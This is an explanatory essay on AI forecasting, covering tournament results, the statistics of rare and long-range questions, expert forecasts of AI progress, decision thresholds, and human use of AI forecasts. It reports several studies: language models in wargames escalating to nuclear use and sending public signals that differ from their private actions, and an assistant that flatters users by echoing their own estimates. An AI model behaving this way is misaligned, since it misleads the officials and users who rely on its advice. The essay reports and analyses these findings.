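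*We should be scaling RL on forecasting* argues that models can learn to forecast even though chance affects the outcomes, and compares this with ordinary language-model training. The next word in a text is also partly random, and sometimes a typo, but models learn to predict it because the errors average out over many small updates. This is a good reason to expect that training can work with enough questions, but it doesn't show how much better than the best humans models could become.

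The spring tournament is weak evidence that there is little room for improvement. Averaging forecasts helps only to the extent that they differ, and averaging the Pro and bot teams' probabilities would have gained only about 0.4 points per question. The evidence is weak because two teams could agree this closely either by being near the limit of achievable accuracy or by reading the same news and making the same mistakes.

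Scores over the next two years could refute the prediction. Metaculus holds three seasons a year, so two years would provide 594 questions if each season had 99 shared questions. If scores vary as much as they did in summer 2026, the 95% interval for the bots' average lead would be about ±2.6 points. An average lead of 8 points would put the whole interval above 5, which would be hard to call near human level. With that lead, the bots would typically give about 76% to an outcome that happened and that the Pros had given 70%. If the bot team started level and gained 0.9 points a month, its lead would average about 11 points over the two years. An interval entirely between −5 and 5, while models kept improving at other difficult tasks, would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

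On ForecastBench, two more years of improvement at 0.016 a year would lower a system's score from 0.086 to about 0.054. The comparison with superforecasters should use questions that need judgment, because the Forecasting Research Institute thinks many systems already beat superforecasters on data questions. It also needs new forecasts from superforecasters.

The human side of the comparison also needs a fixed definition. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%. If Pros can consult a system as good as the best bot, they can match the bot by copying that system, so a tie would not show whether there is a ceiling. A fair test would record the Pros' forecasts before they consult any AI forecaster and again afterwards.

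## Long-range questions, AI progress and strategic judgment

Nearly all the evidence on AI forecasters comes from questions that resolve within months. ForecastBench collects forecasts for dates up to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and plentiful data. Governments preparing for more powerful AI also want to know whether an international agreement would hold, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. Four difficulties make it hard to show that anyone is good at such questions:

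- **Long horizons.** A five-year forecast takes five years to score, and by then developers will have replaced the system that made it several times.
- **Rare events.** Most of them never happen, so a forecaster can give them the wrong probability for decades without making a visible mistake.
- **Events without precedent.** Past wars give a rough base rate for the next one. Nothing comparable exists for machines that outperform people at most work.
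- **Questions nobody can grade.** If two countries sign a treaty and no war follows, nobody can observe whether there would have been a war without it.

A question about human extinction by 2100 has all four problems, since nobody would be left to record a "yes".

### Telling 1% from 3%

Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unlikely disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 3% chance, and the true probability is 1%. When a disaster doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009, so the better forecaster gains 0.0008. When one does happen, the scores are 0.9801 and 0.9409, and the better forecaster loses 0.0392. The expected advantage per question is

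0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392 = 0.0004

Chance moves the gap on a single question by a standard deviation of about 0.004, ten times as much. More generally, if the true probability is p and the rival says q, the expected gap is (q − p)² and its standard deviation is 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)). The expected gap therefore reaches two standard deviations after

N = 16p(1 − p)/(q − p)²

questions. That is about 400 if the truth is 1%, and about 1,160 if the truth is 3% and the rival says 1%. A ministry that settled 20 such questions a year would have to wait between 20 and 58 years, and the questions would have to be unrelated. The log score doesn't help much, since it needs about 580 questions in one case and 840 in the other.

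Short records can even favour the wrong forecaster. If 30 independent disasters each have a 3% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance that none does, and a forecaster who said 1% then scores better on every question than one who correctly said 3%. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because a 3% risk is three times as large as a 1% risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks for probabilities this small in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

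| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are a careful record of expert opinion, but they have no track record because the years to 2030 cannot be repeated to test them. A question about smaller disasters is more useful for testing. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

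### The record on AI progress

In 2022, the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of its 172 questions that have since resolved. Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

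| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but all four depend on how fast language models improved, so they amount to much less than four separate tests. The experts were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. A tendency to expect fast technological progress would explain both results. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

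Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

The institute then checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with views about long-term risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The best short-term forecasters therefore disagree about extinction risk, so deferring to them doesn't settle the question. Short-term skill may still help with long-range questions, but nobody can check yet because the answers aren't known. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

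Forecasts made a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for most benchmarks were right or fairly close. The one large miss was a cybersecurity benchmark, on which AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had slightly overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Whether people guess too high or too low therefore depends on what they are forecasting.

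One of LEAP's recent forecasts of AI capabilities, however, looked too low within weeks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that models complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the panel's eighth survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

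The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows the superforecasters moving towards the experts. Both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had started.

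These forecasts, all made by humans, show that excellent results on elections and wars are not enough to show that a forecaster can predict AI progress well. They don't tell us how well an AI forecaster would predict it.

### When later opinion decides the answer

Some questions about AI have no agreed measurement, so the institute has people judge the answer later. The panel's AGI question will resolve "yes" if more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it around 2050. The vote makes it possible to grade forecasts, but the grades measure how well forecasters predict the panel's opinion, which may differ from the facts.

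The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. At first it wrongly presented the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios. Someone certain that 2030 will be a borderline case might expect 60% of the panel to choose "moderate" and 40% "rapid" without thinking that rapid progress has a 40% chance. The institute revised its report after critics explained the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

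Another approach is to look for earlier events that ought to change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried experts put the chance at 20% and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates. The answers can show who was right about the next few years, but each side still has to decide how much to revise its estimate for 2100.

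### A treaty at 1%

Scott Alexander ran into these problems when he asked two AI forecasting systems for the probability of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic verification of what data centres are doing. He reports in the July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten that FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander says his movement has recently put its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty.

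He gives two reasons for not deferring to the forecasts. AI forecasters have a good record on questions such as who will win the next election, but there is much less data on how well they predict long-term, society-wide or "truly weird" events. He also notes that AI experts, including safety advocates, have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He admits that rejecting the systems the first time they seriously challenged his worldview is "a bad look".

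His first reason, the missing track record, is a good reason to trust the 1% less, but not to think the true figure is higher, because the systems could just as well have overestimated it. His second reason does favor a higher figure, but the 2022 tournament supports it mainly for benchmarks. A treaty depends on what two governments are willing to sign and let each other inspect, and technical experts have no comparable record of predicting that.

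Both systems agree that the probability is low, but this is weak evidence because they may share blind spots. The difference between their forecasts is impossible to test. By the formula above, it would take about 1,100 questions to tell a 1% forecaster from a 2.2% forecaster if the true probability were 1%, and there will be only one such treaty. As with the common-cold project, a low probability also doesn't settle whether the work is worthwhile.

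### Wargames with language models

An adviser also has to judge how an opponent will react and which option is best. Researchers have tested this with wargames, exercises in which players take the roles of governments in a conflict. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models were also very sensitive to how the scenario was framed and hardly distinguished between kinds of opponent.

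Payne studied what happens when a crisis lasts long enough for players to build reputations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

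At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options for making concessions.

Deadlines changed the results dramatically:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
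|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost in games without a deadline, but it often escalated sharply near the end of games that had one. All six of its wins in twelve games came in games with deadlines, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the wins had fallen at random. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

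In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the 19th. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2's past behavior had been a good guide until that turn, which decided the game. An average score over all 19 turns would have hidden most of this failure, and a forecaster with excellent average scores could likewise mislead a government at a decisive moment.

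The high rate of nuclear use is harder to interpret, because the rules rewarded it. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain won the game. This rule alone could have produced GPT-5.2's losses, which Payne takes as confirmation of the theory that rivals exploit restraint. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons freely under the same rules, but Payne had no human group for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues had one, but the models they tested are now long out of date.

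For a real government, the most useful result is the effect of deadlines, which suggests that officials should describe a crisis to a model in several ways, with and without time pressure, and be wary if the advice changes. The games can't show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real minister, because the models were playing fictional leaders, some described as risk-takers, and trying to win. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Advice on arms control would need separate tests, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers arms control and proliferation as well as escalation.

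### Choosing between research proposals

Governments and donors also have to decide which research to fund. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experts' judgment about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

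Even that 60% may be luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%, because a guessing model's score on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. There is some evidence of real skill, since Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That implies it scored only about 23% on the other 18 pairs, where it seems to have given too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question.

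Newer models have not closed the gap. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). In forecasting tournaments, by contrast, better general models have usually made better forecasts. A likely reason for the difference is that companies can train models on tasks with checkable answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a safety proposal was a good idea. The benchmark also has so few pairs that it could miss a modest improvement.

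The experts' 77% should also be interpreted carefully. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without filtering for confidence, so the benchmark covers the minority of cases where experts have a fairly stable opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each. A reader commenting on Anthropic's *TASTE* post objected that this sort of test doesn't allow enough resources to form a considered view. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so although TASTE can show a funding agency that current models are poor substitutes for its expert reviewers, it can't show whether the proposals those reviewers preferred would have succeeded.

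*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to measuring an outcome because it compares AI research proposals with later human work. Six models used the research literature up to 2025 to write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The proposals shared many tasks and methods with papers people published in those fields in 2026, but rarely the same concrete approaches. This overlap doesn't establish whether the ideas were good, since a model might have found something everyone else had missed. However, expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave their lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared. Their ratings of likely success are also forecasts, which researchers could check by carrying out a random sample of the proposals.

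## From a probability to a decision

A forecast helps people decide only when it changes their choice. A funding agency, for example, gains nothing from an accurate forecast that a proposal will succeed if the agency would have funded it anyway. For simple choices, people can calculate when a forecast would change the decision.

### When a forecast changes a choice

Suppose Norhaven's city council can put up temporary flood barriers for €10 million. If the river floods without them, the city will suffer €100 million of damage that the barriers would have prevented. In general, if protection costs C and the avoidable loss is L, protecting is cheaper on average when

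pL > C, or p > C/L

where p is the probability of the loss without protection. Norhaven's threshold is 10/100, or 10%.

| Forecast | Expected loss without barriers (€ million) | Cost of barriers (€ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 10 | no barriers |
| 15% | 15 | 10 | barriers |
| 45% | 45 | 10 | barriers |
| 60% | 60 | 10 | barriers |

Revising the forecast from 8% to 15% changes the council's decision, but revising it from 45% to 60% doesn't, because the barriers were already worth their price at 45%. Yet if the revised figures are the true probabilities, the second revision improves the expected Brier score by 0.0225 and the first by only 0.0049, so the larger improvement in score would bring the council no benefit.

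A farmer who can save €100,000 of livestock by spending €50,000 should act when the probability of a flood is above 50%, so only the second revision matters to the farmer. The Brier score in effect averages over people with different thresholds. Suppose a flood would cost each unprotected person 1, and protection costs each person t, where t is also their threshold and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the forecast is q, everyone with a threshold below q pays for protection. If the flood comes, each person with a threshold above q loses 1 when protection would have cost only t, and this avoidable loss averages (1 − q)²/2 over everyone. If no flood comes, each person with a threshold below q has wasted t, which averages q²/2 over everyone. Both results are exactly half the Brier score. A forecaster with a better score is therefore more useful to this imaginary group as a whole, but may be no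 more useful to an official who faces one decision with one threshold.

Extra accuracy in a forecast is worth something only if it changes a decision. When a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, to use Coefficient Giving's example, the forecast is important but gives most people no clear reason to do anything differently. Some advocates of forecasting overlook this. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, who notes that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars and values one percentage point of extra accuracy at tens of billions. His estimate is more plausible as an average over many decisions, a few of which would have been close enough for the extra point to change them.

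To use the rule, the council has to estimate the damage. If that could be between €50 million and €200 million, the threshold could be between 5% and 20%, with higher damage giving a lower threshold, and a better damage estimate might help more than a better forecast. The council also has to check what the forecast assumes. A forecaster who expects the barriers to go up will rightly give a low probability of serious damage, which the council could misread as a reason not to put them up.

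### Splitting up a worry

De Neufville thinks the real challenge may now be using forecasts, since a probability on its own is hard to act on. Decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

They often start with a worry too vague to forecast, such as whether Norhaven is safe this winter. Coefficient Giving sought tools that break such questions into smaller ones about things people can measure, including early signs and necessary conditions. The council might ask:

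- Will the reservoir upstream be full on 1 January?
- Will the river rise above the quay wall before March?
- How likely is a flood with the barriers up, and how likely without them?

The last of these asks for two conditional forecasts. They look like exactly what the council needs, but they can be badly misleading.

### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Suppose the barriers prevent only half of floods, and the council is much more likely to put them up when the reservoir is full.

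| | Reservoir full (20% chance) | Reservoir not full (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the council puts up barriers | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a flood without barriers | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of a flood with barriers | 30% | 2.5% |

The council puts up barriers in 26% of cases (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and most of those are cases with a full reservoir. The probability of a flood given barriers is therefore

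(0.18 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.025)/0.26 = 21.5%

The same calculation for the cases without barriers gives 6.5%. Both forecasts are correct, and a forecaster who always gave them would be perfectly calibrated. But a council member who compared them would conclude that barriers more than triple the risk of a flood.

To find the effect of the barriers, the council has to keep the chance that the reservoir is full at 20% in both cases. The risk is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16% without barriers and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 8% with them, so the barriers halve it.

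This also changes the decision. Barriers that prevent half of floods save only €50 million per flood on average, so the threshold rises to 20%, and a 16% risk doesn't justify putting them up today. But if the reservoir fills, the risk jumps to 60%. Waiting until it fills costs €2 million on average, because there is a 20% chance of spending €10 million, and prevents €6 million of damage. Acting now costs €10 million and prevents €8 million. As long as the barriers can go up quickly, knowing the reservoir's level is worth more than a slightly better forecast of the flood.

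Real conditional forecasts have the same problem. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July survey in which 568 political scientists rated American democracy at 60 out of 100. They expected a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican wins without Donald Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. The winner wouldn't necessarily cause the 23-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings, because unfair elections could both make one result more likely and lower the rating whoever won. Mantic's company forecasts with and without 50 scenarios need the same caution.

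One remedy is to ask what would happen if a coin toss decided the policy, since the result of the toss would give no information about the reservoir. But such a question is hard to score, because governments rarely choose policies at random. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) report in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* that IARPA ran a research programme on counterfactual forecasting from 2017 to 2021.

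### Three tools that don't quite exist yet

In February 2026, Forethought described three tools that could supply more than a single number:

- **Superforecasting by query.** A user asks something vague, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The tool turns this into several precise questions, forecasts each one and explains how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. It also gives a warning on subjects where its record is weak.
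- **Scenario planning on demand.** A user describes a situation and a possible response. The tool runs hundreds of simulations in which language models play the main actors and a "game master" model judges what happens. It then reports common outcomes and the points where a small change made a large difference.
- **Automated analysis of public information.** A reader clicks on a news report about, say, a company's announcement and sees the company's likely incentives, with evidence for several explanations.

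Forethought considers basic versions of all three feasible. The first has the clearest path to improvement because developers can score its forecasts. Scenario planning is much harder to check. If 300 of 1,000 simulations end in war, 30% is a good estimate of the probability of war only if the game master's judgements are realistic. In Payne's crisis games, adding a deadline was enough to change how the models behaved. Automated analysis is limited because the most revealing facts are often private, and people would learn to publish only what makes them look good. Forethought thinks the tools would probably do more good than harm but isn't sure, partly because schemers could use them too and the richest users might get the best versions.

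A reader with experience of scenario planning objected on Forethought's newsletter that the process is often more valuable than its output, because much of the benefit comes from putting the relevant people in a room and making them think about the future. If software did this for them, they might lose the skill and feel less connected to future generations. They might also accept the software's options without adding what they know themselves. Someone replying for Forethought sympathised and suggested building tools that help people do more scenario planning. The reader then wondered whether a busy organisation would use the time it saved for more planning.

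The UK Government Office for Science used the traditional process to produce *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For the first version, in 2023, more than 70 experts helped reduce 32 combinations of uncertain factors to 13, then voted for the five most informative. The office didn't publish the results until April 2025 and had to replace them in June 2026 because AI had changed so much. Software could clearly speed up this process. The scenarios deliberately come without probabilities, since officials are meant to test their policies against all five. That works well for finding policies that do tolerably in every scenario, but to decide on an expensive policy that is worthwhile in only one, officials need at least a rough probability of that scenario.

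The objection seems right about tools that deliver a finished report, but much weaker for tools that draft scenarios overnight for people to argue about the next day. The objection rests on experience, but an organisation could test it by having some teams do the whole exercise, giving others only the results, and comparing their plans.

### What happens when people take AI's advice

The 991-person trial that Metaculus cites took place in November 2023. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked the participants to forecast six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo prompted to act as a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model told not to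 forecast.

Compared with the control group, people's errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the bad one. When the researchers asked the bad assistant directly, it overestimated the number of arrivals by 471%. But people didn't simply copy its answers. On a question about commercial flights, the bad assistant's own answer was 46% too high and the good assistant's was 4% too low, yet people who used the bad assistant made smaller errors than those who used the good one.

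The good assistant looks better if we exclude the question about the Bitcoin network's computing power. On the other five questions, it reduced errors by 41%, compared with 29% for the bad one. However, Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that the trial doesn't show why the advice helped. Perhaps people who don't know whether an answer is in the thousands or the millions benefit from almost any discussion of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and it wasn't designed to show whether people improved on the model's own forecasts.

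That last question matters more now that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study on Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Students and other adults in Berkeley each answered ten questions, working in teams of three, some with one of four language models and some without. Ming then sorted the people who had AI by how they used it.

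| Forecaster | People | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, barely better than those without it and far worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the model did about as well as the market, while the nine who used it to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

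These results call for a lot of caution. People chose how to use the model, and the nine best had also scored much higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any method. The data also look odd. If the published interval is right, the 35 unaided people's scores typically differed by less than 0.01, but luck over ten questions would normally spread them several times as widely. Ming excluded another participant for a Brier score of −0.005, which is impossible because a Brier score is an average of squares. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger trial.

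If the pattern holds, copying a good model is a much smaller problem than asking it for reassurance. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely, and a flattering assistant agrees. If they started from 50% before considering any evidence, and treat the agreement as independent evidence as strong as their own, they should multiply their odds of 7 to 3 by another 7 to 3 and arrive at about 84%. But the assistant has only repeated their opinion, so if 70% was right, their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.23. They could avoid this by asking for the model's forecast before revealing their own. Neither trial tested the effect of flattery directly, which would require randomly assigning some people a deliberately agreeable assistant.

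Withholding the answer altogether also has drawbacks. Ming gave another 30 people a model that only asked questions. Those who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI, and nearly everyone disliked the model.

Combining human and AI forecasts after each has been made separately doesn't reliably help either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, in which combining the best human's predictions with the best model's did no better than using the model alone. The tournament didn't test people and models working together.

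Organisations face a further problem if all their advisers consult the same system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately ask one authoritative source. As with repeated runs of one model, averaging ten advisers' forecasts helps much less when they share the same mistakes, though the organisation still appears to have ten independent opinions. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this reduced benefit from averaging and found no consistent sign of it, but their participants answered individually and could use the assistant as little as they liked.

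### Why officials ignored accurate forecasts

US intelligence agencies had accurate probability forecasts for a decade and hardly used them. Their classified prediction market, which opened in 2010, collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) estimate from interviews that finished intelligence reports cited forecasts from the market and from IARPA's tournament about twice a year. No office would take permanent responsibility for the market, and its funding ran out in 2020. No interviewee knew of any attempt to put the tournament's forecasts into finished reports, although the agencies did train analysts with the Good Judgment Project's training module.

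The US intelligence community's prediction market may have been less impressive than its supporters believed. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found that it was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But the reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so five analysts had to read them and infer probabilities. Mandel (2019) disputes the conclusion in a commentary whose title begins *Too soon to tell*. Stastny and Lehner's experiment also found that, on average, reading the reports didn't make the analysts more accurate.

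Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the forecasting programmes, and sorted their explanations for the low use:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Analysts had little to gain professionally from citing the forecasts. Some may have feared a record of their mistakes, or a system that counted a junior analyst's opinion as much as a senior one's. One interviewee had assumed the forecasters were bored people without a proper job. The percentages reflect the opinions of a small group that the researchers found largely through their own contacts, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the first three obstacles and the last two is large.

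One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Under the cost-loss rule, that difference matters only when the decision's threshold lies between those two figures. Officials could check whether it does by working out their threshold before asking for a forecast.

Ciocca and colleagues also interviewed policy experts and former analysts, most of whom preferred percentages to words. When asked what "moderately likely" meant, most gave figures between 50% and 75%. US intelligence standards define "likely" as 55% to 80%, so someone who would act only at 70% or above cannot tell from the word whether the forecast meets that threshold. The interviewees also wanted to know the evidence on both sides, who had made the forecast and how it had changed over time.

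AI systems can supply all of this within minutes, on whatever question an official has that day. This should make forecasts more relevant, since a common complaint about the old programmes was that their questions weren't. But clear explanations mainly address the lack of transparency, which few interviewees blamed for the programmes' low use. AI won't by itself give analysts a reason to cite a forecast that contradicts their boss. Many interviewees thought a senior official who demanded forecasts would make the greatest difference, and that applies equally to AI forecasts.

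Britain's government platform, Cosmic Bazaar, attracted more people. By April 2021, about a year after its launch, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues treat it as a possible model for the United States, but these figures measure participation, not whether the forecasts changed any minister's mind. Businesses have had similar trouble. The former Good Judgment Project member mwstory reports in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that few organisations have set up such projects and that most of those have since abandoned them.

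### AI forecasts in public use

Bright Line Watch's July 2026 report is a good example of what AI forecasters now contribute outside tournaments. It compares forecasts by political scientists, the Metaculus community and three AI systems about threats to American democracy. One question was whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. The community gave this a 7% chance. Preseen's system forecast 100% and FutureSearch's 99%, because a former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress in January, soon enough after leaving the navy to count. Metaculus then resolved the question as "yes". FutureSearch's system also found a government contract that settled a second question, and evidence from both systems led Metaculus to annul a third as badly worded.

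The same systems gave high probabilities on four other questions because they interpreted past events as meeting the criteria, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient. Preseen's system gave a 98% probability that at least one state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the community forecast was 3%. Readers couldn't have told the discoveries from the misreadings by the probabilities alone, but they could check the written reasons, which Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes with their dates.

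The community's forecasts and the median AI forecast were much more closely correlated for 2027 and 2028 (0.88) than for the period ending in 2026 (0.30). Nothing had happened yet in 2027 or 2028 for anyone to find or misread.

So far, these forecasts have helped correct the questions in a forecasting tournament, but they haven't informed a policy decision. Some of the disagreements were large enough to affect one. Before the November elections, the community gave a 17% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. The political scientists' forecast, adjusted for their past pessimism, was 14%, and the AI systems' forecasts ranged from 26% to 42%. An election office that would pay for extra security above a 20% risk would have done so based on any of the AI forecasts, but not on either of the human ones.

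## Philanthropic funding and commercial supply

Donors paid for much of the infrastructure that AI forecasters now compete on. In February 2024, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, made forecasting a separate grant area with two full-time staff. It had already supported Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security. Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* that the team aimed to get more decision-makers to use forecasts and to supply accurate forecasts on questions that might affect their choices. Tereick acknowledged that the team didn't yet know which kind of project was most promising.

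Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on AI closed on 6 February 2026. It planned to spend $8 million to $10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer of them than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving continues to make what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including one concerned with advanced AI.

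Neither notice gives a reason for the decision, so the closure alone isn't evidence that Coefficient Giving had lost confidence in forecasting. The notices also don't name the successful applicants, so they can't be used to judge the request by what it produced. *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (Sempere, 2026) mentions one loss, a grant related to Sempere's forecasting newsletter that will not be renewed.

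### What the request hoped to buy

Half of Coefficient Giving's request for proposals concerned forecasting. The funder wanted systems that answer forecasting questions, tools that write explicit models of how the quantities in a problem affect one another, and tools that explain forecasts to readers with different backgrounds. It would fund another accuracy benchmark only if applicants made a strong case that the benchmark improved on ForecastBench, Bench to the Future and the Metaculus tournaments. Companies could apply but had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits.

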